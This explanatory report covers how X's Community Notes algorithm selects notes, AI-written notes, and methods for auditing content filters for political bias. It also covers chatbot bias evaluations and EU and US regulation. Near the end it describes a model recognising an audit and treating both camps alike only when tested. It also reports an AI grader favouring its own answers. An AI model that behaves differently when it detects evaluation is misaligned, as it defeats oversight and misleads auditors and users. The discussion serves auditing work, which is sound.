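predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

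The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides, so it accounts for the approval a note gets from its own side. The "note's helpfulness" term captures the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain, and only this term counts towards the threshold. The fitting procedure also penalises large values. Andreou and Sirivianos use settings that match X's published code and penalise helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03). The algorithm therefore attributes a good rating to shared politics whenever it can.

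Suppose 100 contributors rate two notes on the message "The council is closing our library TONIGHT." Eighty are from camp B, which wants shorter opening hours, and 20 are from camp A, which doesn't. Note 1 reads "Another lie from people who want the rest of us to pay for their hobby." Note 2 reads "The agenda lists a consultation on opening hours, not a closure." Camp B is at +1 on the viewpoint scale and camp A is at −1. The overall mean is 0.2, and we ignore leniency and the penalties.

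| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from camp B (80 people) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average rating from camp A (20 people) | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Result with a threshold of 0.4 | Not shown | Shown |

For note 1, the equation has to give 1.0 for camp B and 0.0 for camp A, so 0.2 + helpfulness + viewpoint = 1.0 and 0.2 + helpfulness − viewpoint = 0.0. Helpfulness is therefore 0.3 and viewpoint is 0.5. For note 2, both camps give 0.7, so viewpoint is 0 and helpfulness is 0.5. A simple vote would have chosen note 1, the insult, because camp B had four times as many raters. Bridging chooses note 2, which both camps find fairly useful, and adding another 1,000 raters from camp B wouldn't change that.

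X uses a threshold of about 0.4. A note also needs roughly ten ratings in practice, and the algorithm rejects any note with a viewpoint of 0.5 or more in either direction, so note 1 would fail that check too.

### How much it shows, and how fast

Most notes never reach the public. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published 10.85% of the 2.33 million notes with enough ratings to analyse. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams, 9.0% for COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% for elections and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. X thus publishes the smallest share of notes on the subjects where people disagree most, as the design implies.

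Published notes don't always stay up, either. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes up to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared, so about 7% of all the notes were displayed and stayed up.

The notes that do appear seem to be good. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached. But notes arrive late. Arora and colleagues cite a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while half of a typical post's reposts happen within 6.25 hours. If the remaining reposts keep halving every 6.25 hours, about 87% of all reposts happen before the note appears. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 before it got a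 verdict, so writing notes faster could remove more than half of the wait.

### What changed when AI began writing notes

AI writers joined in September 2025 and have greatly increased the supply of notes. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86% a year later. X's own AI writer produced about half of the notes shown, though its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. On 42% of the posts with a published note, no human had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors were content with the AI's note, but human writers may simply not have noticed some of those posts.

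Contributors also seem to like AI notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher on the 0-to-1 scale, and left-leaning raters did much the same. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X published 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones, but this comparison is unfair to the AI because X let it see a post only after enough users had asked for a note, so its notes came later and collected fewer ratings.

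Having people and AI write notes together has worked less well so far. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which an AI drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the suggestions improved the drafts, but only 1.8% of these notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by humans alone. The most likely reason is that AI has made notes plentiful while too few people are willing to rate them. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones, and most people who rated a first version never rated the second.

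X's AI writer deals with this scarcity by predicting what contributors will approve. One model picks posts that are likely to earn a published note, another writes notes after learning from ones that people found helpful, and a third deletes notes it predicts will be rejected, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves contributors a lot of time, but it risks creating the gap between "helpful" and "correct" described in the previous section. Although approval from both camps is a much better target than approval from one, it still doesn't reward the AI writer for a true note that one camp will reject.

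### Can someone capture the vote?

X says that its staff can't edit notes, and it publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can check much of this. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have launched similar systems based on X's algorithm, but Lloyd and colleagues found that none of the three publishes its code or data. X still sets the threshold and decides who may contribute, so bridging limits an operator's power over individual notes much more than its power over the rules.

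Organised raters are a more immediate threat. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that contributors had rated helpful within about three hours. The corrected post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later it lost its helpful status. Researchers found at least 20 similar appeals on this Telegram channel and one other. Nobody can prove that the appeal caused this note to lose its status, since many notes do so anyway.

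It's easier to block a note than to get one approved, because one camp can block it alone. In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm made few mistakes when every rater judged every note. When ratings were sparser and raters favoured their own side, it suppressed over 40% of the helpful notes, though the simulated raters may be more biased than real ones.

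### What agreement cannot do

Suppose the council publishes figures showing that hardly anyone visits the library after six, and a contributor posts them as a note. Camp B rates it 1. Camp A thinks the council has falsified the figures and rates it 0. The insult got the same ratings, so the algorithm gives the note the same helpfulness of 0.3 and X doesn't show it. Because the algorithm uses only ratings, it can't distinguish a true note that one camp refuses to believe from a partisan jibe. Bridging therefore fails to show accurate notes when the camps disagree about facts, which is often when readers most need help.

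The filter can also fail in the opposite way, by publishing an error that both camps share. Agreement between opponents is good evidence against partisan bias, but it is no evidence against mistakes unrelated to politics. Suppose everyone believes that the council meets at seven, although it has moved the meeting to five. A note giving the time as seven gets a 1 from both camps, scores 0.8 for helpfulness and is published. The parent relies on it and arrives two hours late.

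Which opponents have to agree also matters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters differ along a second dimension, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding this dimension to the model cut its error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third made almost no further difference. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, they found that X had published 71.5% of those that also barely divided raters on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most.

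X would publish even fewer notes if it required agreement along both lines, but accepting agreement along either would let through some that one group strongly rejects. It isn't obvious which X should choose, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave the question open. Whoever chooses decides which disagreements count, so the system still depends partly on the operator's judgement, even though the operator never intervenes on individual notes.

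### Notes for the whole web

In Forethought's plan for notes across the whole web, predictions of which notes readers will find helpful would depend on where a claim appeared, since a medical forum and a football site have different readers. Collecting enough ratings is now harder than writing the notes. If a million items a day deserved a note and each note needed ten ratings, people would have to supply 10 million ratings a day. At that rate, about three weeks of ratings would equal the full set that Andreou and Sirivianos used, which Community Notes took more than five years to collect.

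One way around this is to reuse notes that people have already approved. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received notes on X in one week of May 2026 and searched Bluesky for posts that repeated them. They found 916 matches, covering 140 of the claims. In 48% of the matches, the note already existed when the Bluesky post appeared, so readers could have seen it immediately.

Matching notes to posts automatically is harder. In a separate test, 72.6% of Crossnote's matches were right. In one kind of error, a post says "That guy is only sorry because he got caught" without naming anyone, and the system attaches a note about a particular celebrity's apology. Notes also go out of date, as when the system attaches one about today's temperature to a post about tomorrow's forecast. The contributors who approved a note on X never saw the Bluesky post, so they vouched only for the note's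 content, and an LLM decides whether it fits the post.

Forethought's other shortcut is to have classifiers predict whether readers will agree with a note, so that it can go live before anyone has rated it, and to check the predictions against real reactions later. This would solve the delay. But until those reactions arrive, readers see notes that the operator's model predicts both camps will accept, under a label that suggests they already have. To be honest with readers, the operator would have to mark such notes as predictions and remove them quickly if the ratings contradict the predictions.

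The real reactions have to come from both camps, and this may be the hardest condition to meet. Community Notes works because X already has users on each side. A browser extension starts with whoever installs it, and if those are mostly people from camp A, the system has few opponents whose agreement it can look for. Greek-language notes on X are a mild example of what happens when the pool of raters is small. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publishes 7.8% of them, against 10.85% of notes overall, and that most of the gap closes after adjusting for how few ratings they attract. Letting users choose their filter could make opponents even scarcer, because if each camp picks its own, each filter will have plenty of raters but almost nobody who disagrees with them.

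## How can outsiders audit a filter for bias?

Whoever controls a filter, people outside it will want to check that it treats both camps in a dispute alike. They have six main methods, which differ in how much help they need from the operator. (The next section covers when the law entitles them to that help.)

| Method | Access it needs | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Source code and settings, ideally with the trained model | Written rules and weights, including deliberate favouritism | Preferences the model learned, and whether the live system runs the same code |
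| Flip tests | A way to submit items and see the verdicts | That changing a name changes the verdict | Bias that depends on wording, topic or choice of sources |
| Test accounts | Accounts that the operator doesn't block | What a particular history leads the filter to show | How it treats real people, whose histories are longer and messier |
| Donated data | Volunteers who install a browser extension | What real users saw | Items that never reached them, and people who don't volunteer |
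| Error rates by group | A sample of decisions, including unflagged items, and independent labels | Whether one camp's honest posts get more wrong flags | The cause of the gap, and any bias in the labels |
| Randomised trials | Users who let researchers switch the filter on or off | How the filter changes what people see, believe or do | Which part of the filter is responsible |

An auditor will usually need at least two of these, because the methods that show what a filter does rarely show why.

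### What X's code releases made visible

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, so it is the best test of how much outsiders can learn from published code. The January 2026 release showed how the system fits together, but PPC Land found no training data, trained model or advertising code in it, although Elon Musk had promised to include the last of these. X uploaded everything at once, so outsiders couldn't see how the code had changed over time. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who called the code "redacted" and worried that it gave only a pretense of transparency.

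In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions openly contained preferences for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. In the 2026 system, a trained model ranks posts, so a preference of this kind could exist only in the numbers the model has learned, where nobody can read it. Wiedemann believes that the model does favour right-wing and populist posts, because they provoke more reactions and the model learned from reactions. That's plausible, but the January code can't confirm or refute it. Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment on how the feed affects users is better evidence than the code, even though it tested an older version.

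The code X published in May showed the ranking formula but still not its weights, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*. In July, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the live system matches it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

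The August release went much further. Antipov says it includes the working weights, the rules that limit a post's visibility, the systems that score spam and abuse, and the code that X uses to train and run its ranking model. X also supplied synthetic data and smaller configurations, so outsiders can run the code without X's infrastructure. They can now find rules that would be hard to guess from the feed. One label for breaches of civic integrity can restrict a post to its author's own page. Another rule helps small accounts by moving some new posts towards the 15th or 16th place in a feed.

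Readers of X's published code now have a good chance of finding any rule written to demote one party's posts, but they can't tell how the rules work in practice. For example, the code shows that posts with certain spam labels disappear from strangers' recommendations, but not whether the spam detector wrongly labels camp B's posts more often than camp A's. Running the code on synthetic data doesn't answer this either, because a model trained on invented reactions won't learn the preferences that X's model learned from real ones. Until outside reviewers have compared the published code with the live system, everyone else has to take X's word that they match.

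*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford-led study described earlier, found that Democrats saw more ragebait. Someone who read only the published formula would have had no reason to expect this, because none of its weights refers to a user's party.

Publishing code also helps people who want to game the ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in 2023 that this is no objection to transparency in principle, since platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it. In X's code, for example, a report affects a post's ranking only if the person reporting it saw it in their home feed, according to Antipov. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore achieve little.

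### How many items does a fair test need?

Comparing error rates doesn't require any code, but it does require a lot of posts. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of camp A's honest posts and 8% of camp B's. The number of honest posts an auditor needs from each camp is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false-flag rates. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (its significance level). Here, *n* is 7.85 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,060. The auditor would expect 53 wrong flags for camp A and 85 for camp B. With only 100 posts from each camp, the expected numbers would be five and eight, and the test would detect the difference only about one time in seven.

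| False-flag rates, A and B | Honest posts needed from each camp |
|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | 8,160 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,060 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 6% and 14% | 220 |

Finding a small gap therefore takes a lot of reading. People have to check whether each post is honest without knowing whether the filter flagged it, and they must read more than 2,120 posts because some will turn out to be manipulative. An auditor also learns less from ten posts by the same author than from ten posts by different people, since the filter may be reacting to that author's style.

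A flip test needs fewer items because it compares two versions of the same item. The auditor might write "The people who want to keep the current hours have packed tonight's meeting with their friends", then change "keep" to "cut" and submit both versions. Suppose the filter flags both versions of 4.5% of the items, only camp B's version of 3.5% and only camp A's version of 0.5%. The overall rates are again 8% for camp B and 5% for camp A, but about 350 items, each in two versions, are enough to detect the difference with the same power. The auditor can also write honest items from scratch, which avoids most of the labelling.

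Researchers can also swap details other than political parties. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in descriptions of international conflicts and scores the pairs of answers for five kinds of bias. It counts a refusal as unequal treatment only if the model refuses to answer about one country but not the other. Forethought suggests testing whether a model favours its own maker by changing the company in an otherwise identical scenario. To test a filter this way, an auditor could submit the same complaint about the model maker's chatbot and about a rival's. Forethought also suggests testing for flattery by changing the user's stated views while keeping the question the same.

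Changing a name can also change whether a statement is true. If a post about one party's voting record becomes false when it names the other party, the filter can correctly treat the two versions differently. Invented local disputes avoid this problem, but they are less like the posts people read. A filter can also pass every flip test and still penalise vocabulary that one camp favours. This may be true of the models that Loru and colleagues tested, whose explanations for rating news sites as unreliable included political terms. To find this bias, an auditor has to compare the filter's error rates on real posts from each camp.

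### Watching the filter at work

A ranking filter responds to each user's history, so an auditor has to supply one. Automated accounts, like those that Ghasemian and colleagues used on YouTube, can do this with little effort. An auditor could create two accounts that differ only in which camp's page they visited, then compare what each is shown. This provides good evidence of what caused a difference, but a test account lacks the friends and ten-year history that a real user may have, and a platform may block it.

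Donated data comes from real users. A browser extension like those in the feed experiments can record which posts appeared, in what order and with which flags. It can't record the posts the platform left out, and a desktop extension misses what people read in phone apps. Volunteers also differ from typical users. An auditor who recruits through camp A's mailing list will learn little about how the filter treats camp B.

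To measure a filter's effects on people, auditors need to switch it on and off at random. They can sometimes do this without the platform's cooperation. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, paid X users to stay on one of its two feeds. If software turns a personal filter off on randomly chosen days, users see everything that arrived, including the kind of item the filter would normally bury. Comparing those days with the others would show what the filter tends to hide, as well as whether users are better off with it.

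### How Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own models

In late 2025, two leading AI companies published tests of their models' political bias. The tests covered chatbot answers rather than flags or rankings, but many filters run on the same models.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair requested the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three criteria:

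- even-handedness, meaning that both requests got similarly helpful, detailed and well-supported answers
- opposing perspectives, meaning that an answer acknowledged counterarguments
- refusals, meaning that the model declined to help

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the top four roughly equal. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because Claude had its usual system prompt while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic has found that such prompts can noticeably affect the result. The test was also mostly about US politics and assessed only one answer at a time.

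OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 (best) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

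The models were nearly objective on neutral or mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions affected them most. The worst-case scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older ones. OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The rate among political responses would be higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

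Each company measured its models against a standard it wrote itself, which is reasonable for improving a product, but an outsider may not accept that standard. Both also left out things that matter for filters. OpenAI excluded web search, including how the model selects sources, though search may have contributed to the partisan split in Convovo's test of election picks. Anthropic notes that developers who use Claude through its programming interface can configure it to reflect their own values, so Claude's score doesn't show whether a third party's filter built on it is biased.

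Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, which lets outsiders repeat the test. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) adapted Anthropic's grading method to test 11 models in 16 languages. In 12,318 pairs of requests for and against a position, 14.5% of the answers weren't even-handed. Scores ranged from 69% for Cohere's Aya Expanse to 99.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The failures were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and every model gave better help to the side in favour more often than to the side against. "In favour" means supporting a stated topic, such as gender policies or migration flows, so it doesn't always match one political side.

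Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model to write passages for a position, against it and neutral on it, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Changing the language of the prompt moved this neutral point much more than changing the model. An audit in English may therefore miss a bias that Spanish-speaking users would encounter, although the researchers can't fully separate the effect of a language from that of their particular translations.

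Replacing a word or phrase in a neutral prompt with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", also moved the neutral point, by 0.163 on the study's scale. Changing the model moved it by 0.085, and changing the language moved it by 0.284. An auditor who tries only one wording could easily mistake an effect of the wording for a difference between two products.

### When an AI grades the audit

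Reading tens of thousands of answers by hand costs too much, so auditors use AI graders. This is risky if the grader has the same bias as the filter. In the extreme case, an auditor uses the model behind a filter to check the filter's own flags. The model marks nearly all of them correct for both camps, even if the true rates of wrong flags are 6% and 14%.

Anthropic checked its results with other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The 92% is well above what chance would produce, but chance agreement is high here. The six models' scores average about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Two graders can also agree because they share a bias.

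The choice of grader can change the result of an audit. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models grade the same 2,419 pairs, and the share graded even-handed ranged from 85.9% with Gemini 3 Flash to 97.2% with GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini therefore failed about five times as many pairs as GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers examined 12 pairs where these two graders disagreed, and sided with Gemini on 11 of them. GPT-5.4 mini tended to accept a pair if both answers contained real text, even if one rebutted the arguments it was supposed to make. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar fault in GPT-5, which sometimes passed a pair when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

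A grader may also be lenient towards its own work. Cohere's Command A rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two graders did. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini showed no such favouritism, with differences of less than half a point. Auditors therefore have to check each grader for this bias.

Averaging several graders is only a partial remedy, because it keeps any error they share. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three graders that had seemed left-leaning, right-leaning and fairly centrist in earlier tests, and they agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. The researchers also gave them three control answers, one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced. The graders separated the three well, but the controls revealed a shared error, as the graders didn't place the balanced answer exactly in the centre.

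*Poli-Bias* adds three more safeguards. A second model from another company rescores every pair, both graders rescore some pairs with the countries' names hidden, and two people judge 50 pairs without seeing the graders' scores. Hiding the names is especially useful in a flip test, because if a score then changes, the names probably affected it. Human judgments help because, as Forethought points out, small errors in the first AI systems may compound when AI systems judge other AI systems. If people from both camps independently label a few hundred items, the auditor can compare the AI scores with labels that don't depend on those systems.

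### Finding what a filter left out

Omissions are harder to audit than wrong flags, which readers can see and dispute and auditors can count. To find an omission, an auditor has to know what the filter could have shown, and usually only the operator has that list. Even the operator's list may be incomplete. X, for instance, scores only the posts that its system has already picked from millions of candidates, so a log of scores won't include the posts that missed this first cut.

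To audit an email filter, outsiders can open a test inbox, send it matched messages from both camps and see where each one lands. For summaries, they can write discussion threads that contain equally important facts in favour of each camp, then count how many the summaries keep for each. If 100 summaries keep 300 facts, and 180 of them favour camp A while 120 favour camp B, chance is an unlikely explanation. This imbalance could exist even if every fact is accurate and every summary looks reasonable on its own.

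Real use is harder to audit without records. For each decision, a filter should save enough for someone else to reconstruct it later. Here is what it might save when it demotes the library message:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | The exact message, its sender and the time it arrived |
| Action and rule | Moved from 3rd to 40th place under the rule on social pressure, with a score of 0.71 against a threshold of 0.60 |
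| Sources | The council's agenda, as it read when the filter checked it |
| Model version | The model's release number, its instructions and the ranking weights in force |
| What ranked lower | For each item in the morning digest, the items it beat to a place, with their scores |

The rule shows where a value judgement entered, and the list of sources shows whether the filter used sources from only one side. With the model version, an auditor can rerun the decision, preferably several times, because an LLM can answer the same request differently. The losing items are the main evidence of omissions. The model's written explanation is also useful, but it can't replace this information. Schneider and colleagues found that an explanation can be coherent even when the verdict is wrong.

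The record would take little storage. At 2 kilobytes per item, a filter that handles 200 items a day would produce about 150 megabytes a year. Privacy is harder to protect, because the record would contain the parent's mail and what her friends told her in confidence. She could keep the record on her own device and give auditors only totals, or the results of running their test there. Forethought argues that an inspectable audit trail would help settle disputes about which tools deserve trust, and so reduce the incentive to build misleading ones.

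X has taken a small step in this direction with Under the Hood, a tool that lets some users download a file showing which labels that might limit visibility X applied to their account or posts in the past month. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that users need at least ten posts in that month, and Antipov says the trial began with a random selection of accounts at least a year old. Hutchinson's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) quotes X as saying it wants people to judge for themselves whether it limits their reach.

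This helps authors, who may not notice that X has hidden a post from strangers if their followers still see and like it. But the file contains only totals, not a record of each decision, and it doesn't help readers find out what they missed. If a few thousand authors from each camp donated their files, researchers could compare how often X labels each group, though a gap alone wouldn't prove bias.

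### Personal histories, updates and recognisable tests

Personalisation means there may be no single filter to audit. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* found that the 2023 code, combined with data, produced a system that was effectively different for everyone. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of camp B's honest posts for nine users in ten, but 35% for the tenth. The average of 8% makes a severe problem for the tenth user look mild. An auditor with a fresh account would probably see the 5% rate and miss the problem. Testing a range of histories and languages helps, but it multiplies the number of items needed because each group requires its own sample.

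Updates can make an audit out of date before anyone reads it. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted in 2023 that platforms tend to change their ranking weights often. Some settings in X's code also depend on which experimental group a user is in, so two people may get different versions on the same day. The best remedy is to automate the audit and run it on every new version. But at a 5% significance level, a perfectly fair filter tested on 20 versions has a 64% chance of failing at least once, so auditors should confirm any failure with fresh items before they accuse an operator of bias.

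An operator could also train a filter on the test, and a capable model may recognise a test without such training. For example, it may detect that a thousand messages differ only in a party's name, which is unlike a real inbox. If it treats both parties alike whenever it detects this pattern, the audit shows only how it behaves when tested. Forethought suggests changing the evaluation methods from time to time, which makes it harder to do well by learning a particular test. Auditors can also plant a few test items among ordinary messages, compare the results with a sample of the filter's real decisions, and treat a large difference as a warning sign.

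Such a difference could come from wording alone, so it wouldn't prove that the model had recognised the test. Amayuelas and colleagues (2026) found that even a near-synonym changed what models wrote, and test items usually differ from real messages by much more than one word. Auditors could rewrite the test items in the style of real messages and run them again to separate the two explanations. If the gap between the camps then appears, the original test was misleading, whether or not the model had recognised it as a test.

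## Who can force a filter to be open or to change?

An auditor who finds that a filter buries one camp's posts can publish the result, but only a law or a contract can force the operator to hand over records or fix the fault. A European Union law imposes some of these duties on the largest services. American law mostly protects filters from the government, and federal officials have instead used their powers over purchasing and competition.

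### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Peers (2026) explains that it covers platforms of every size, but its most prominent rules apply only to "very large" platforms and search engines, those that about a tenth of the EU's population visit each month. In practice, the threshold is 45 million users. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025) dates the rules for these services from August 2023, and those for other platforms, except small firms, from February 2024. Five duties matter most for filters:

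| Duty | Who has it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main ranking criteria and why they matter | All platforms except small firms | No need to publish the weights |
| Offer a feed or results not based on profiling | Very large services | Users have to choose it |
| Assess systemic risks every year, and reduce them | Very large services | The company assesses itself |
| Pay for an independent audit every year | Very large services | The company picks the auditor |
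| Give researchers access to data | Very large services | Internal data is only for research on systemic risks |

A platform could probably satisfy the first duty by saying that it favours posts the user is likely to reply to, without adding that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. The option without profiling ignores the user's history but needn't be neutral, since a feed of posts that the owner picked for everyone would seem to qualify.

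Data access could help auditors most, because usually only the operator knows what a filter left out. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two routes to this access. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request internal data, and others, including those at nonprofits, have a right to publicly accessible data on the service. The group AlgorithmWatch is using the first route to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. A request for internal data could in principle cover the posts that a ranking system considered and rejected, though a platform can object that the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

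### Chatbots, inboxes and browser add-ons

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox very large platforms, bringing the total to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. Its new duties start in January 2027.

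It is less clear which rules apply when ChatGPT answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system", but this is untested. If OpenAI doesn't have to, the strictest rules could cover ChatGPT's summary of today's news but not its summary of a discussion the user pasted in.

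The platform rules cover services that spread users' content to the public, so they don't cover private email. They most likely don't cover a browser add-on that runs on the user's own computer either, since it neither hosts nor spreads other people's posts. EU law therefore gives outsiders much more insight into how X ranks a post about the library than into how an email filter ranks the same message, although this parent would get the news by email.

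### Three years of enforcement against X

The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on December 5, 2025, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and it hadn't given researchers the data access that the law requires. None of the three breaches concerned how X ranks posts.

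X then promised to screen researchers' applications faster, give them public data for free and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect it themselves. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, judged the plan insufficient because its audit measures were weak. The Commission accepted the plan anyway in July 2026, after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit. An auditor will therefore not confirm that researchers have the access the law requires until more than three years after the investigation began.

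X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. A Commission spokesperson said the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

Cases about ranking itself are moving more slowly. In January 2026, the European Commission extended the recommender-systems part of its investigation into X and opened a new investigation into Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In November, it preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the law by drawing users into "rabbit holes" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok can respond before any final decision.

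Negotiation can be quicker. TikTok agreed to binding changes to its advertising archive about seven months after a preliminary finding against it, though it then had up to a year to make them, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). But a fair ranking is harder to specify than an advertising archive.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) discusses the tens of thousands of sexualised images of children that people made with Grok and spread on X. She asks what regulators can achieve on more contested harms if they can't enforce the law in a case like this. Her question applies to political bias in filters, which is a highly contested harm.

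### The AI Act's narrow ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative AI outright, and this ban covers an AI system of any size, including a browser add-on. Under Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, a system is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
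3. It leads someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A parallel ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with similar conditions about distortion and harm.

A chatbot that deceives a pensioner into handing over her savings would probably qualify. A filter that wrongly hides 14% of camp B's honest posts and 6% of camp A's almost certainly wouldn't. The gap may be unintended, nobody can show that any single hidden post changed a decision, and shorter library hours are hardly what the law means by significant harm. It would be difficult to prove a case even against a deliberately manipulative chatbot. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, heavier use of manipulative cues didn't make a model significantly more persuasive, so counting cues in a transcript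 would help prove the first condition but do little to prove the third.

The ban also only limits what AI systems may do to people. It doesn't oblige anyone to protect readers from manipulation, so whether anyone offers a good filter depends on the market.

### How American law protects filters

American law, by contrast, starts by protecting people who filter. Section 230 protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. A separate provision, which Ethan Zuckerman invoked for his browser extension, protects makers of filtering tools. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court applied this second protection to security software that blocked another company's programs. The same court limited that protection in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), ruling that it doesn't cover a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons.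 A company whose filter hid news about better filters might therefore lose its immunity if someone could prove that its motive was anticompetitive.

Section 230 mainly covers other people's content. A flag such as "this article misrepresents the study" is the operator's own statement, and so is a summary, so an operator could probably face a defamation suit if either one misrepresents an accurate article. The law may therefore favour operators that reorder or remove items without explanation over those that explain their decisions, which is unfortunate for users because they can check an explanation.

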